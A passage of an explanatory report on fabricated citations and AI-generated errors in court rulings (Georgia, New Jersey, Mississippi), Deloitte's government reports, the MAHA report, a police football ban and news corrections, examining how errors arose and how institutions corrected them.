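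Heavy sanctions are hardest to justify against people who have no lawyer. Macintosh Zheng argues that they use AI because they can't afford legal help, and that they can't tell from a well-formatted list of cases that it might be false. Sanctions can't deter them from a mistake they don't know they are making. The cost to the opponent is just as real, however, and an unrepresented person who files more false citations after a clear warning no longer has that excuse.

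For a first mistake, a judge could strike the false citations, explain what went wrong and allow one new filing. The Oregon Supreme Court did something similar in a second case that June, when it fined a party $500 over arguments that nobody could verify in Oregon case law and let the party refile. A second chance works only if the person can check cases without relying on the same chatbot, so the judge's explanation should probably include the address of a free case-law site.

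## Fabricated material in judges' own rulings

An invented case is more serious in a judge's ruling than in a lawyer's brief. A judge who finds one in a brief can strike it before it affects anyone's rights, but the parties must obey a ruling once the court issues it, even if the reasons given are false. Lawyers elsewhere can also cite the ruling, and they have less reason to check a judge's opinion than an opponent's brief.

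Only the court that issued a ruling, or a higher court, can change it. A lawyer who spots a false citation in an opponent's brief can threaten sanctions, but if the citation is in a ruling, the lawyer has to either raise it with the judge, who will probably go on deciding the same case, or appeal at the client's expense.

### How a lawyer's text became a Georgia court's order

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. His wife, Nimat Shahid, had moved to Texas after they separated, and he served her by publication, printing a notice in a newspaper instead of delivering the divorce papers to her. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't made a reasonable effort to find her.

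According to the Georgia Court of Appeals opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, then filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial judge held a hearing and refused to reopen the divorce, in an order that relied on two of the seven. The judge evidently didn't look up either case. Lynch appears to have prepared the order too. American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. This saves time, but it makes the judge's own reading the main check on a text written by an interested party.

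Shahid told the appeals court about the two cases when she asked it to hear her appeal, which it could have declined to do. Lynch did not respond to the point in the brief, but dropped the two cases and cited four others on the same question. Two of those appear to be fictitious, and the other two had nothing to do with the question. In all, 11 of the brief's 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request for legal fees.

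The fake cases helped Shahid challenge the order even though she had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The appeals court held that Shahid had overcome this presumption by showing that the two cases cited in the order did not exist. She might have had more difficulty if the order had misread two real cases.

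On 30 June 2025, almost three years after the divorce, the court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500, the most its rules allow. The judges did not decide whether Esaam had looked hard enough for his wife, so she could argue that point again at the new hearing.

They also left open "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order. The court reviews legal errors and does not hear new evidence, so it could not settle the question. Watkins thought the pattern of citations suggested AI but wrote that the court could "only speculate". The case is therefore better evidence of how easily a court can adopt a party's text as its own than of errors made by AI.

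### Judge Neals and the CorMedix opinion

On the day of the Georgia decision, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its drugs. He denied the company's request to dismiss the suit.

ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the errors that CorMedix's lawyer listed. Neals's opinion cited three earlier decisions in support of the shareholders, but the courts had dismissed the claims in all three. It attributed quotations to rulings that did not contain them, including one that referred to "classic evidence of scienter" (scienter is the legal term for an intention to deceive). It also attributed two statements to CorMedix that nobody in the case had alleged the company made.

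The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* calls these errors made-up citations. That is a little misleading, because the decisions on the lawyer's list seem to be real, although the opinion gave the wrong court and year for one of them. Someone who checked only whether the cases existed could have found nothing wrong with most of the opinion.

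Lawyers in another lawsuit noticed the errors first. Within about three weeks, shareholders suing a different drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the new opinion to their own judge as persuasive authority. According to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes*, lawyers in that case warned earlier in July that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies". The shareholders' lawyers later said they would withdraw the citation.

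Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, wrote to Neals on 22 July that the judge's opinion had misreported three cases. He said his client was not asking for reconsideration, only for Neals to consider amending the opinion or taking other action. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, 23 days after issuing it. According to the docket entry, he had entered it in error. The entry did not mention AI, and his office declined to comment. An unnamed source soon told reporters that a temporary assistant had used an AI tool.

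Neals confirmed this in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him about it. In a letter quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His office and the intern's law school both prohibited this. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, he said that his office normally put opinions through several layers of review, but that this was an early draft that should never have reached the docket.

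All three misreported outcomes favoured the side that won, and readers of the opinion couldn't tell which parts of the reasoning had come from Neals. The errors don't show that he would have ruled differently with accurate research.

### Judge Wingate's restraining order

Three weeks after the CorMedix opinion, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a ruling with more obvious errors. Teachers, students, parents and several organisations had sued over House Bill 1193, a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July 2025, Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which stopped the state from enforcing the law until he could consider the matter more fully.

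The order named people and groups who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. Mississippi's attorney general's office, which was defending the law, told Wingate about the problems two days later. Its lawyers probably did not need a legal database to find most of them, since they knew who was suing the state and had the text of the law.

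Wingate removed the order on 23 July, the day Neals withdrew his opinion, and replaced it with a corrected version still dated 20 July. When the state asked what had gone wrong, he called the errors clerical. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge fix clerical mistakes and oversights. He also pointed out that neither side had asked him to cancel or change the restraining order.

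A clerical mistake is usually a slip in recording what the judge decided, such as a wrong date. The rule might cover one misnamed plaintiff, but it seems unlikely to cover declarations from people nobody can trace. Wingate's argument that the correction left the result unchanged was stronger, though it didn't explain where the false material came from.

The corrected order still contained a fabricated citation. Mississippi Today reported that month that the order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 federal appeals court decision, and that a search had failed to find the case. Christina Frohock, a law professor interviewed for the article, was reluctant to conclude from the errors alone that Wingate's office had used AI.

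In a letter dated 21 October, three months after the order, Wingate (2025) answered Grassley's questions through Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts. He admitted that a law clerk, a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting, had used the AI search tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public material on the docket. The Star-Herald reports that Wingate also said the clerk had entered no confidential information.

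He explained the missed errors much as Neals had. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this early draft had skipped them and was docketed by mistake. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) quotes him as blaming "a lapse in human oversight".

That explains the first order but not *Cousins*. Wingate's office issued the replacement after the state had warned it about serious errors, so one would expect someone to have checked every citation. Either nobody ran the checking software on the replacement or somebody overlooked the result.

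In all three cases, someone hurt by the ruling, or by a citation of it, brought the errors to light. The winning side has little reason to look for them. The Volokh Conspiracy sensibly advises litigants to check any adverse decision for hallucinations, because this costs less than an appeal. But checking is easier for CorMedix, or for a state government with its own lawyers, than for a person without a lawyer.

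### The dispute over the original orders

Mississippi's lawyers wanted Wingate to put the first order back on the docket, marked as superseded. They expected the case to go to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi. News From The States reports that they argued all parties were entitled to "a complete and accurate record" for that court's review. Wingate refused. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, he held that the court had no obligation to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

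Grassley took up the same complaint in October and asked both judges to restore their original rulings to the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Both replied that they had already been transparent because the docket included a notice that the court had removed the inaccurate ruling.

A court can reasonably take down a false opinion. The Outlook shareholders relied on Neals's ruling while it was still in force, and an unmarked copy on an official docket could mislead others. But readers cannot learn what was wrong with an opinion from a notice that it was removed. An appeals court may need the original to judge how serious the errors were, and other lawyers may need it to recognise the same false quotations elsewhere.

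A court can avoid both problems by keeping the original ruling on the docket, clearly marked as withdrawn. Mississippi had asked for much the same thing.

Wingate kept the original date on the corrected order, which made it more misleading. Someone who opened only that version would have thought it was the text that took effect on 20 July. This was a silent edit because he did not explain the errors, even if the docket showed that he had removed something.

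### New procedures and interim guidance

Grassley published the judges' letters in October 2025, along with a reply from Conrad. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the changes each judge made. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft opinion, order and memo. His staff must also print every case a ruling cites and attach the copies to the final draft. Neals adopted a written policy that bars law clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders. He also adopted a policy of reviewing opinions at several levels.

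Wingate's printing rule should catch nonexistent cases such as *Cousins*, because there is nothing to print. Judge Aycock, in Mississippi's other federal district, similarly demanded that lawyers bring her copies of the cases they had cited. Wingate's rule would do less to catch misdescribed cases, like those in the CorMedix opinion, unless the reviewer reads the printouts.

Neals's new rules look much like his old ones. By his own account, his office already prohibited AI research and reviewed drafts, but the intern broke the ban and the draft was docketed without review. A written policy may help with temporary staff who don't know the office's habits, though this intern had also broken a strict law school policy. Another layer of review helps only if no draft can reach the docket without it. Wingate's rule has a small practical advantage because anyone who handles a draft can see whether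 the printed cases are attached.

The federal courts as a whole had no permanent AI policy. An advisory task force set up by the Administrative Office issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two judges took their rulings down. According to Conrad's letter, the guidance allows judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI. It warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, such as deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution when using it on novel legal questions. Users remain accountable for the result, and they should independently verify everything the tool produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it.

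These principles are sound, but the Administrative Office called them general suggestions and temporary guideposts. They don't specify who should check a citation or how a judge would know that someone had. They would also have made little difference in Neals's office, where the rules were already stricter and the judge didn't know the intern was using ChatGPT. A judge is more likely to catch undisclosed AI use if staff must check every citation, however they found it.

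Conrad also wrote that his office did not systematically track incidents in which judges took action over suspected AI use in court filings. The Volokh Conspiracy takes this to mean that the office keeps no statistics on withdrawn opinions either. Grassley called for more decisive and permanent policies and promised to continue his oversight.

### The Fifth Circuit takes the case from Wingate

In August 2025, Wingate replaced the temporary restraining order in the Mississippi lawsuit with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues. In that order, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025), he found that House Bill 1193 conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The state appealed the injunction.

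A year later, on 21 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether the case should go to another judge, News From The States reports. At the hearing, the state's lawyer, Anthony Shults, said it should. He complained that Wingate had called the errors clerical and had not answered the state's request for an explanation. Rob McDuff, for the plaintiffs, replied that the AI draft should not count against the injunction because Wingate had made his decision before the draft was written.

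McDuff may have been right about the order of events, since judges often decide what to do and then have a clerk draft the reasons. But neither side could see what had happened inside Wingate's office, and an appeals court has to work mainly from what a judge wrote. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate.

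On 22 October 2026, the three-judge panel vacated the injunction in an opinion by Judge Jerry Smith and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. The fabrications Robinson describes were in the two July versions of the restraining order, not in the August injunction. The panel also faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent, so AI errors were not the only reason the plaintiffs lost their injunction.

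Smith found that the original order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never joined the case. They included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The order also listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It claimed, with no evidence in the record, that the law had already led three universities or colleges to cancel DEI programmes. It attributed four quotations to the law, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", that do not appear in its text. Smith wrote that the four people whose declarations the order cited "may not even exist".

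He also found fault with the replacement, which the district court had backdated and issued without explanation. It still cited *Cousins* 15 months after Mississippi Today had questioned that citation. By then the injunction had long since replaced the restraining order, so correcting the citation would not have affected the plaintiffs or the state, which may be why nobody had done it.

The panel could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. In a footnote, Smith wrote that the court was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have it. Less careful lawyers might not have kept a copy, and the appeals court would then have seen only the cleaner version.

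Appeals courts rarely take a case away from a judge, and the Fifth Circuit has used two tests to decide when to do it. Under the stricter one, the court considers whether the judge could set aside views that the appeals court had rejected, whether a new judge would help preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste too much work. Under the other, it considers whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. According to Arrington, the panel found that this case met both. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job" and the errors "extraordinarily grave". He also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda.

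Only one other judge, Kurt Engelhardt, joined the part of the opinion with the accusation about a policy agenda. Catharina Haynes agreed only with the last paragraph, which vacated the injunction, sent the case back and ordered that another judge replace Wingate. The accusation goes well beyond the AI errors, which are evidence of carelessness more than of bias.

The panel did not sanction Wingate. Robinson points out that lawyers who file fabricated citations can face fines or referral to the bar for discipline, while the consequence for Wingate was losing this case. Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham University, had told Bloomberg Law after the CorMedix withdrawal that judges can also face sanctions for such errors, because ethics rules require them to work competently and diligently.

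Much of the harm fell on the plaintiffs, who had not written the order. Mississippi can enforce House Bill 1193 again while the case continues, unless the plaintiffs persuade the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal or the new judge to block the law. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but ten pages of its opinion instruct the new judge on how to interpret the law.

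## False references in government reports

Mississippi's lawyers read Judge Wingate's order closely because their client had lost. A government report has no losing side that receives a copy and a deadline for objecting. When a department wants an outside study, it sets the questions, a contractor writes a draft, officials comment on it, and the department publishes the result. The department and the contractor both want to finish on time, and neither gains from finding a false footnote. The people affected by the policy might have a reason to check the report, but they usually see it only once it is public. If officials write the report themselves, there is also no client who might question the work.

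### The Australian welfare review

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, including whether its software followed the law. The framework is the set of rules and software used to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. Penalties start with demerit points and can end with the loss of all payments. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

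Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law include its comments on the nearly finished report. On 1 July 2025 an official proposed a timetable with feedback due by the end of the next day, followed by one day for Deloitte's changes and one for delivery. She also listed 12 problems with the references, of which nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. Somebody had evidently checked the links, but the invented books and articles had no links to check. An official could have searched for the books in a library catalogue, though a client who has hired experts might reasonably expect them to have read their own sources.

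The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) confirms that the final report became public on 14 August. Some accounts give the release date as July because the report is dated 4 July.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, soon noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his own university, with a book he had never heard of. Fortune's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) describes how he alerted the press. On 22 August, eight days after the report was published, the Australian Financial Review asked the department and Deloitte about two books attributed to Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. The report cited one of them six times, with page numbers. The newspaper also asked about an article attributed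 to Carolyn Adams that didn't seem to exist and one by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title.

Deloitte replied to the department that evening, admitting errors but writing that they were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, the newspaper sent further questions that showed that claim was wrong.

The new questions concerned the main text's account of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about Robodebt. Under that scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients based on averaged income data. The report quoted "Justice Davis" as ruling, in paragraphs 25 and 26, that "the burden rests on the decision-maker" to be satisfied that a debt is owed. The judge's name is Davies, and her order contains neither the quoted words nor a paragraph 25 or 26. The case number in the report belonged to an unrelated migration case.

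Department staff then checked the references one by one and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Many needed only a new date or a corrected name, but staff couldn't find about 20 of the cited items or concluded that they didn't exist. One entry was a 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", and the checker noted that there was a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes. The check was inconsistent, as staff corrected the number of an Ombudsman's report in one footnote but passed the same wrong number as accurate in another.

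### How the errors got in, by Deloitte's account

In a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte explained that its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's internal AI tool, just before delivering the work. The team used them to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations from a full list of sources. Staff reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors.

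This explanation fits some of the false references well. The corrected report cites a speech that Justice Melissa Perry gave in Cambridge on 15 September 2014. The false reference had the same date, so a model probably garbled a real entry. The explanation fits the Adams article less well. The nonexistent article was supposedly about lessons from social security, but Deloitte's proposed replacement was a paper about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. That paper would have been an odd choice for the original source list of a welfare report.

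Two web addresses in the original references also ended in fragments such as "dewr.gov.au+2". These resemble the source labels left in text copied from ChatGPT's search answers, which suggests the chatbot may have helped find sources as well as format them. Department staff noticed that one of the two links was broken and marked the other reference as accurate.

The department had agreed to a different use of AI, in which Deloitte analysed the framework's computer code with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o hosted on the department's own Microsoft Azure cloud account. In a second set of released documents (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw objected to Deloitte's statement that it had told the department what caused the errors. She wrote that "at no point" had the firm attributed them to AI. Her staff had been told that citations were poorly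 transcribed.

Deloitte's revised report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), discloses the use of AI only for code analysis. A reader who sees Azure OpenAI mentioned in the methodology would naturally blame it for the false references, but Deloitte said the errors came from ChatGPT and MyAssist. Politiken's correction misled its readers in much the same way. Deloitte's fuller explanation was in a letter to the Finance Department, which the public could read only after a freedom-of-information request.

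Deloitte sent the revised report on 26 September, and the department published it on 3 October, 50 days after the original. A note in it says it corrects citations and the *Amato* summary. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" and left out the false quotation from a judge. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, and the page now says only that this was to address "identified corrections".

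### The refund and who was responsible

On 8 September, Rishniw asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax. She argued that this payment depended on a final report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte paid the refund, which was about 22% of the contract's original value. The Finance Department confirmed the figure of A$97,587 at a Senate hearing in October, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Australian Greens, who wanted a much larger repayment.

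Deloitte had to correct its report and refunded one payment. A partial refund is defensible if the rest of the work was sound, since the false references were a small part of a review that took half a year. But the department's staff also spent time checking footnotes, and the refund included nothing extra for that. A lawyer who files invented cases, by contrast, may have to pay the other side's costs as well as a fine.

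Deloitte's account of its checks changed. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with its training and policies. On 14 October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department's head in a letter that parliament published, and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The later version is more believable, because a reviewer who had looked up even the most frequently cited book would have found no such book. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that the partner in charge was leaving the firm. Accounting Times adds that the Finance Department was investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code for suppliers, and had asked other agencies about the quality of the firm's recent work.

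The department also bears some responsibility. It chose the timetable, put the report on its website and knew that the contractor was using AI for part of the job. But it could not have asked about two other uses of AI that nobody had told it about.

### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte has consistently said that the errors did not affect its findings. This is right for its central finding, that it could give no assurance that the system worked lawfully. Deloitte based this on the code, internal documents and interviews with officials, not on the invented book attributed to Crawford. The reviewers compared 368 of the system's rules with the law and the code, and judged that only 83 fully met the requirements. They also found no record of human decisions in places where the law requires an official to decide.

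Independent support also came from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies and found that cancellations of income support under one section of the law were unlawful. The welfare group ACOSS said in its statement *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* that the Ombudsman's report came out a week before Deloitte's, and it cited both in demanding an end to the penalties.

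Three of the recommendations, on pages 26 and 27, called for software that pauses difficult cases for human review, separate procedures for vulnerable people, and a comparison of decisions in similar cases. All three originally cited the mistitled Carney article. In August, Deloitte told the department that the right source was Carney's "Automation and conditionality", but the September version cites six other works instead.

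An author who had relied on a source but mistyped its title would correct the error by giving the right title. Replacing one article with six different ones suggests that the authors wrote the recommendation first and looked for support afterwards. The companion document, Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), has an even plainer example. It listed a review of academic literature among its methods, and the footnote to that sentence cited Crawford's nonexistent book. The revised statement keeps the sentence but cites a different source in the footnote.

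Deloitte can truthfully say that its recommendations didn't depend on the false sources, but only because some of the recommendations don't seem to have depended on any particular source. That weakens a report whose authority rested partly on its "extensive literature review". The recommendations may still be good. Readers can judge without a citation that sending difficult cases to a human is sensible.

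Rudge also objected to how the report used Carney's work. The report cited it in support of a system built from separate, adjustable modules, although the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and said that modules would leave more room for human judgement. That is an argument for using modules, but it doesn't show that Carney recommended them.

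A critic in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an October press report, said that nobody could trust the recommendations. This goes too far if it extends to the findings about the code, which the false references don't affect. But many readers will draw that conclusion, and Rishniw warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine the credibility of the whole analysis. Unemployed people had the most to lose from that, because the report supported their position on the main question. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government was about to resume some of the most severe penalties in late October 2026, after suspending them for more than two years. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the problems.

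The false quotation from *Amato* could itself have done harm. The real order says that the decision-maker had no material capable of supporting the debt, which is similar in meaning to the invented line. But the invented line reads like a general rule about who has to prove what, and it appeared on a government website under a judge's name, so a welfare recipient might well have copied it into an appeal.

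### Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health service staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, for which the province paid nearly C$1.6 million. Fortune's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research* (2025) credits the discovery to The Independent, a local news outlet, which found at least four false citations in the 526-page document. Some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. The errors stood for about six months, from the plan's release in May 2025 until the outlet published its findings in November. In Australia, the first errors stood for eight days before Rudge's complaint reached the department.

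Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report but had used it "selectively" to support a small number of citations. It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations. The Canadian references seem to have mattered more, however, because the plan used some of them to support claims about the cost-effectiveness of ways to recruit and keep health workers. Unlike a recommendation to treat vulnerable people with care, a claim that a recruitment scheme is worth its cost needs a source or other figures to support it.

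### Documents written by governments themselves

In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. A week later the Washington news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. NOTUS reporters had contacted the supposed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, said she had not written it. NOTUS also found that the report had misdescribed real studies, including one on sleep whose subjects were college students, not children.

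The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". A formatting problem can scramble an author's name or break a link, but it can't produce a reference to a study that nobody carried out. Officials quickly posted a corrected version, in which NOTUS found new errors. The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a tag associated with OpenAI's tools, which is strong but indirect evidence that AI was used.

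In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the entire draft national policy on AI that the government had published for public comment. The news outlet News24 had reported that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references were fictitious. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

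Withdrawing the draft delayed South Africa's policy, parts of which may have been perfectly good. But starting again is least disruptive at the draft stage, because nobody depends on the policy yet. The consultation also formally invited outsiders to read the text critically, an invitation that readers of a finished report don't get. Australia's employment department had a better reason to keep its report in use, since the evidence for the main finding did not depend on the false references.

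### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police in England used a false AI answer as evidence for banning football fans from a match. In October 2025 a safety group led by Birmingham's city council decided, on police advice, to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The police material about the visiting fans mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

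The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of parliament that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to them that he had since learned the error came from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. His letter shows that the head of an organisation may not know which tools his staff use, just as Judge Neals had not known which tools his intern used.

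A quick check of West Ham's results would have shown that the match never happened. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, attributed the force's failure to check to confirmation bias, finding that the police had looked for evidence to support the ban they wanted instead of following the evidence they had. They had also overstated the danger from Maccabi's supporters in ways unrelated to AI. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired that month. By then Aston Villa had already played Maccabi without the away supporters.

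People tend to check a claim more carefully when it conflicts with what they want to do. If Copilot had reported a peaceful match between the two clubs, an officer who favoured the ban would probably have looked it up. A false answer that supports the user's plan is more likely to go unnoticed, and a chatbot is likely to give one if the question already assumes what the user hopes to find.

An institution that says an error made no difference may be right for either of two reasons. Deloitte's main finding stood because its reviewers had examined the code, but a decision can also stand because the people who made it would have done the same regardless of the evidence. Leavitt's defence of the American health report, that the citation problems did not negate its substance, could rest on either reason. Outsiders can tell which applies only by setting the false item aside and checking what evidence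 remains and whether the institution had it before it decided. In Birmingham, Cooke found that the remaining evidence was also unreliable, so deleting the imaginary match would not have repaired the case for the ban.

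## How corrections were published and what they left behind

Readers of Deloitte's replacement report could learn that the first version had contained wrong citations, but not that a chatbot had produced some of them. People who relied on a false text need to know which part was false, and others who use the same tool need to know how it went wrong. A correction that names the people affected clears them publicly, and including the original wording lets readers check the institution's account of its mistake.

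The table compares one example of each form of correction, based only on the institution's own notice or, for the vacated order, the appeals court's opinion.

| Form | Example | What was false | How it arose | Who was affected | What the original said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | Sacramento Bee on Eric Swalwell | No | No | No | No |
| Note with changed text | New York Times on Pierre Poilievre | Yes | Yes | Yes | One word |
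| Removal with a note | Wired on online weddings | No | No | No | No |
| Retraction | Ars Technica on Scott Shambaugh | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacement report | Deloitte's welfare review | Partly | No | No | No |
| Withdrawn ruling | Judge Neals in the CorMedix case | No | No | Parties only | No |
| Vacated order | Georgia divorce case | Yes | Unresolved | Yes | Partly |

The wording of a correction often matters more than its form. Tobitt quotes a note in which Wired wrote only that the article on online weddings "does not meet our editorial standards". Outrider used nearly the same words about Victoria Goldiee's climate story. The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland also removed a Goldiee article, but Tobitt reports that its editor, Joshua King, said he believed the quotations were "falsely attributed to the interviewees" and probably fabricated. He also apologised directly to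 the people in the article.

An outlet may have a good reason to be vague, because a freelancer it wrongly accuses of fabrication can sue. But Wired could have written that it could not confirm that the interviewees existed. That would have warned other editors without accusing anyone.

An explanation also helps readers only if they can find it. Kevin Edwards told Mississippi Free Press readers in detail how he had caught the fake columnist, but the notice on the column's page refers only to the outlet's standards. Someone who follows an old link to that page may never see his explanation.

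The two court examples differ because an appeals court normally gives reasons, while Neals's docket entry contained almost none. Vacating an order cancels its legal effect but does not erase its text.

Silent edits are common in online news. In *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues followed 608,723 articles from American publishers over nine months and found that 27% changed after publication. On average, fewer than 5% of the changed articles carried an editor's note or another explicit correction. They weren't looking for AI errors, and many of the changes were probably harmless, such as spelling fixes or additions to a developing story, but a deleted falsehood could easily go unnoticed among them.

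A note on an article may leave out some of the changes made to it. The New York Times acknowledged correcting a misspelled name, among other things, in an article about Elon Musk, but did not mention that it had rewritten some critical paragraphs in a more neutral tone. Australia's employment department also described only some of Deloitte's changes.

After an audit in 2023, CNET corrected 41 of its 77 AI-written articles. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that a small number needed substantial correction and that several had minor issues, including transposed numbers. But the articles explained financial services, where swapping two digits can make a good loan look terrible, so some of the errors she called minor may have been serious.

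### Undisclosed AI use in articles with no known falsehood

Vague removal notes also leave readers unable to tell whether an article was false, because outlets sometimes remove articles that contain no known falsehood. In 2026, several outlets had to decide what to do about opinion pieces whose writers had used AI without telling readers. The complaints were about how the pieces were written, not whether the facts were right.

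In August, the Financial Times published a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, who argued that Donald Trump's tariffs had failed to shrink the American current account deficit. Readers soon complained in the comments that the column looked like AI writing. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* reports that the paper kept the column and added a note at the top three days after publication. According to the note, AI had condensed a longer draft before the paper received it, and the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process.

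That response was proportionate, since it gave readers the missing fact and they could still judge the argument. However, condensing can introduce errors, as it did when Berlingske's false quotation lost a clause about uncertainty. The paper could have helped readers more by also reporting whether Hausmann had compared the short version with his own draft.

Later that month The Wall Street Journal defended a column by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who had criticised the US treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. The economist Claudia Sahm had posted a result from the AI-text detector Pangram, which rated the entire column as AI-written. In NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller said "of course I used AI", but denied that it had written the whole column and said he had rejected many of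 its suggestions. Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, replied that what matters is whether an article reflects the contributor's original argument and whether the contributor has the standing to make it.

*Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that Druckenmiller had broken no Journal policy. Gigot forbids his own staff to let AI draft a column, but he said in an article excerpted by Talking Biz News that the question is more complicated for outside contributors, who aren't professional writers. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the Journal's newsroom staff and their union worried about the precedent.

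Gigot is probably right that the column expressed Druckenmiller's real opinion, but that is no reason not to tell readers how he wrote it. One sentence under the column would have let them decide whether it mattered, without having to learn it from a detector result on social media.

Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, had complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of one of them. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, to suggest subheadings and sometimes to find better phrasings. Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, said the site's guidelines prohibit AI but admitted that nobody had sent them to Tarnawsky before she submitted the article.

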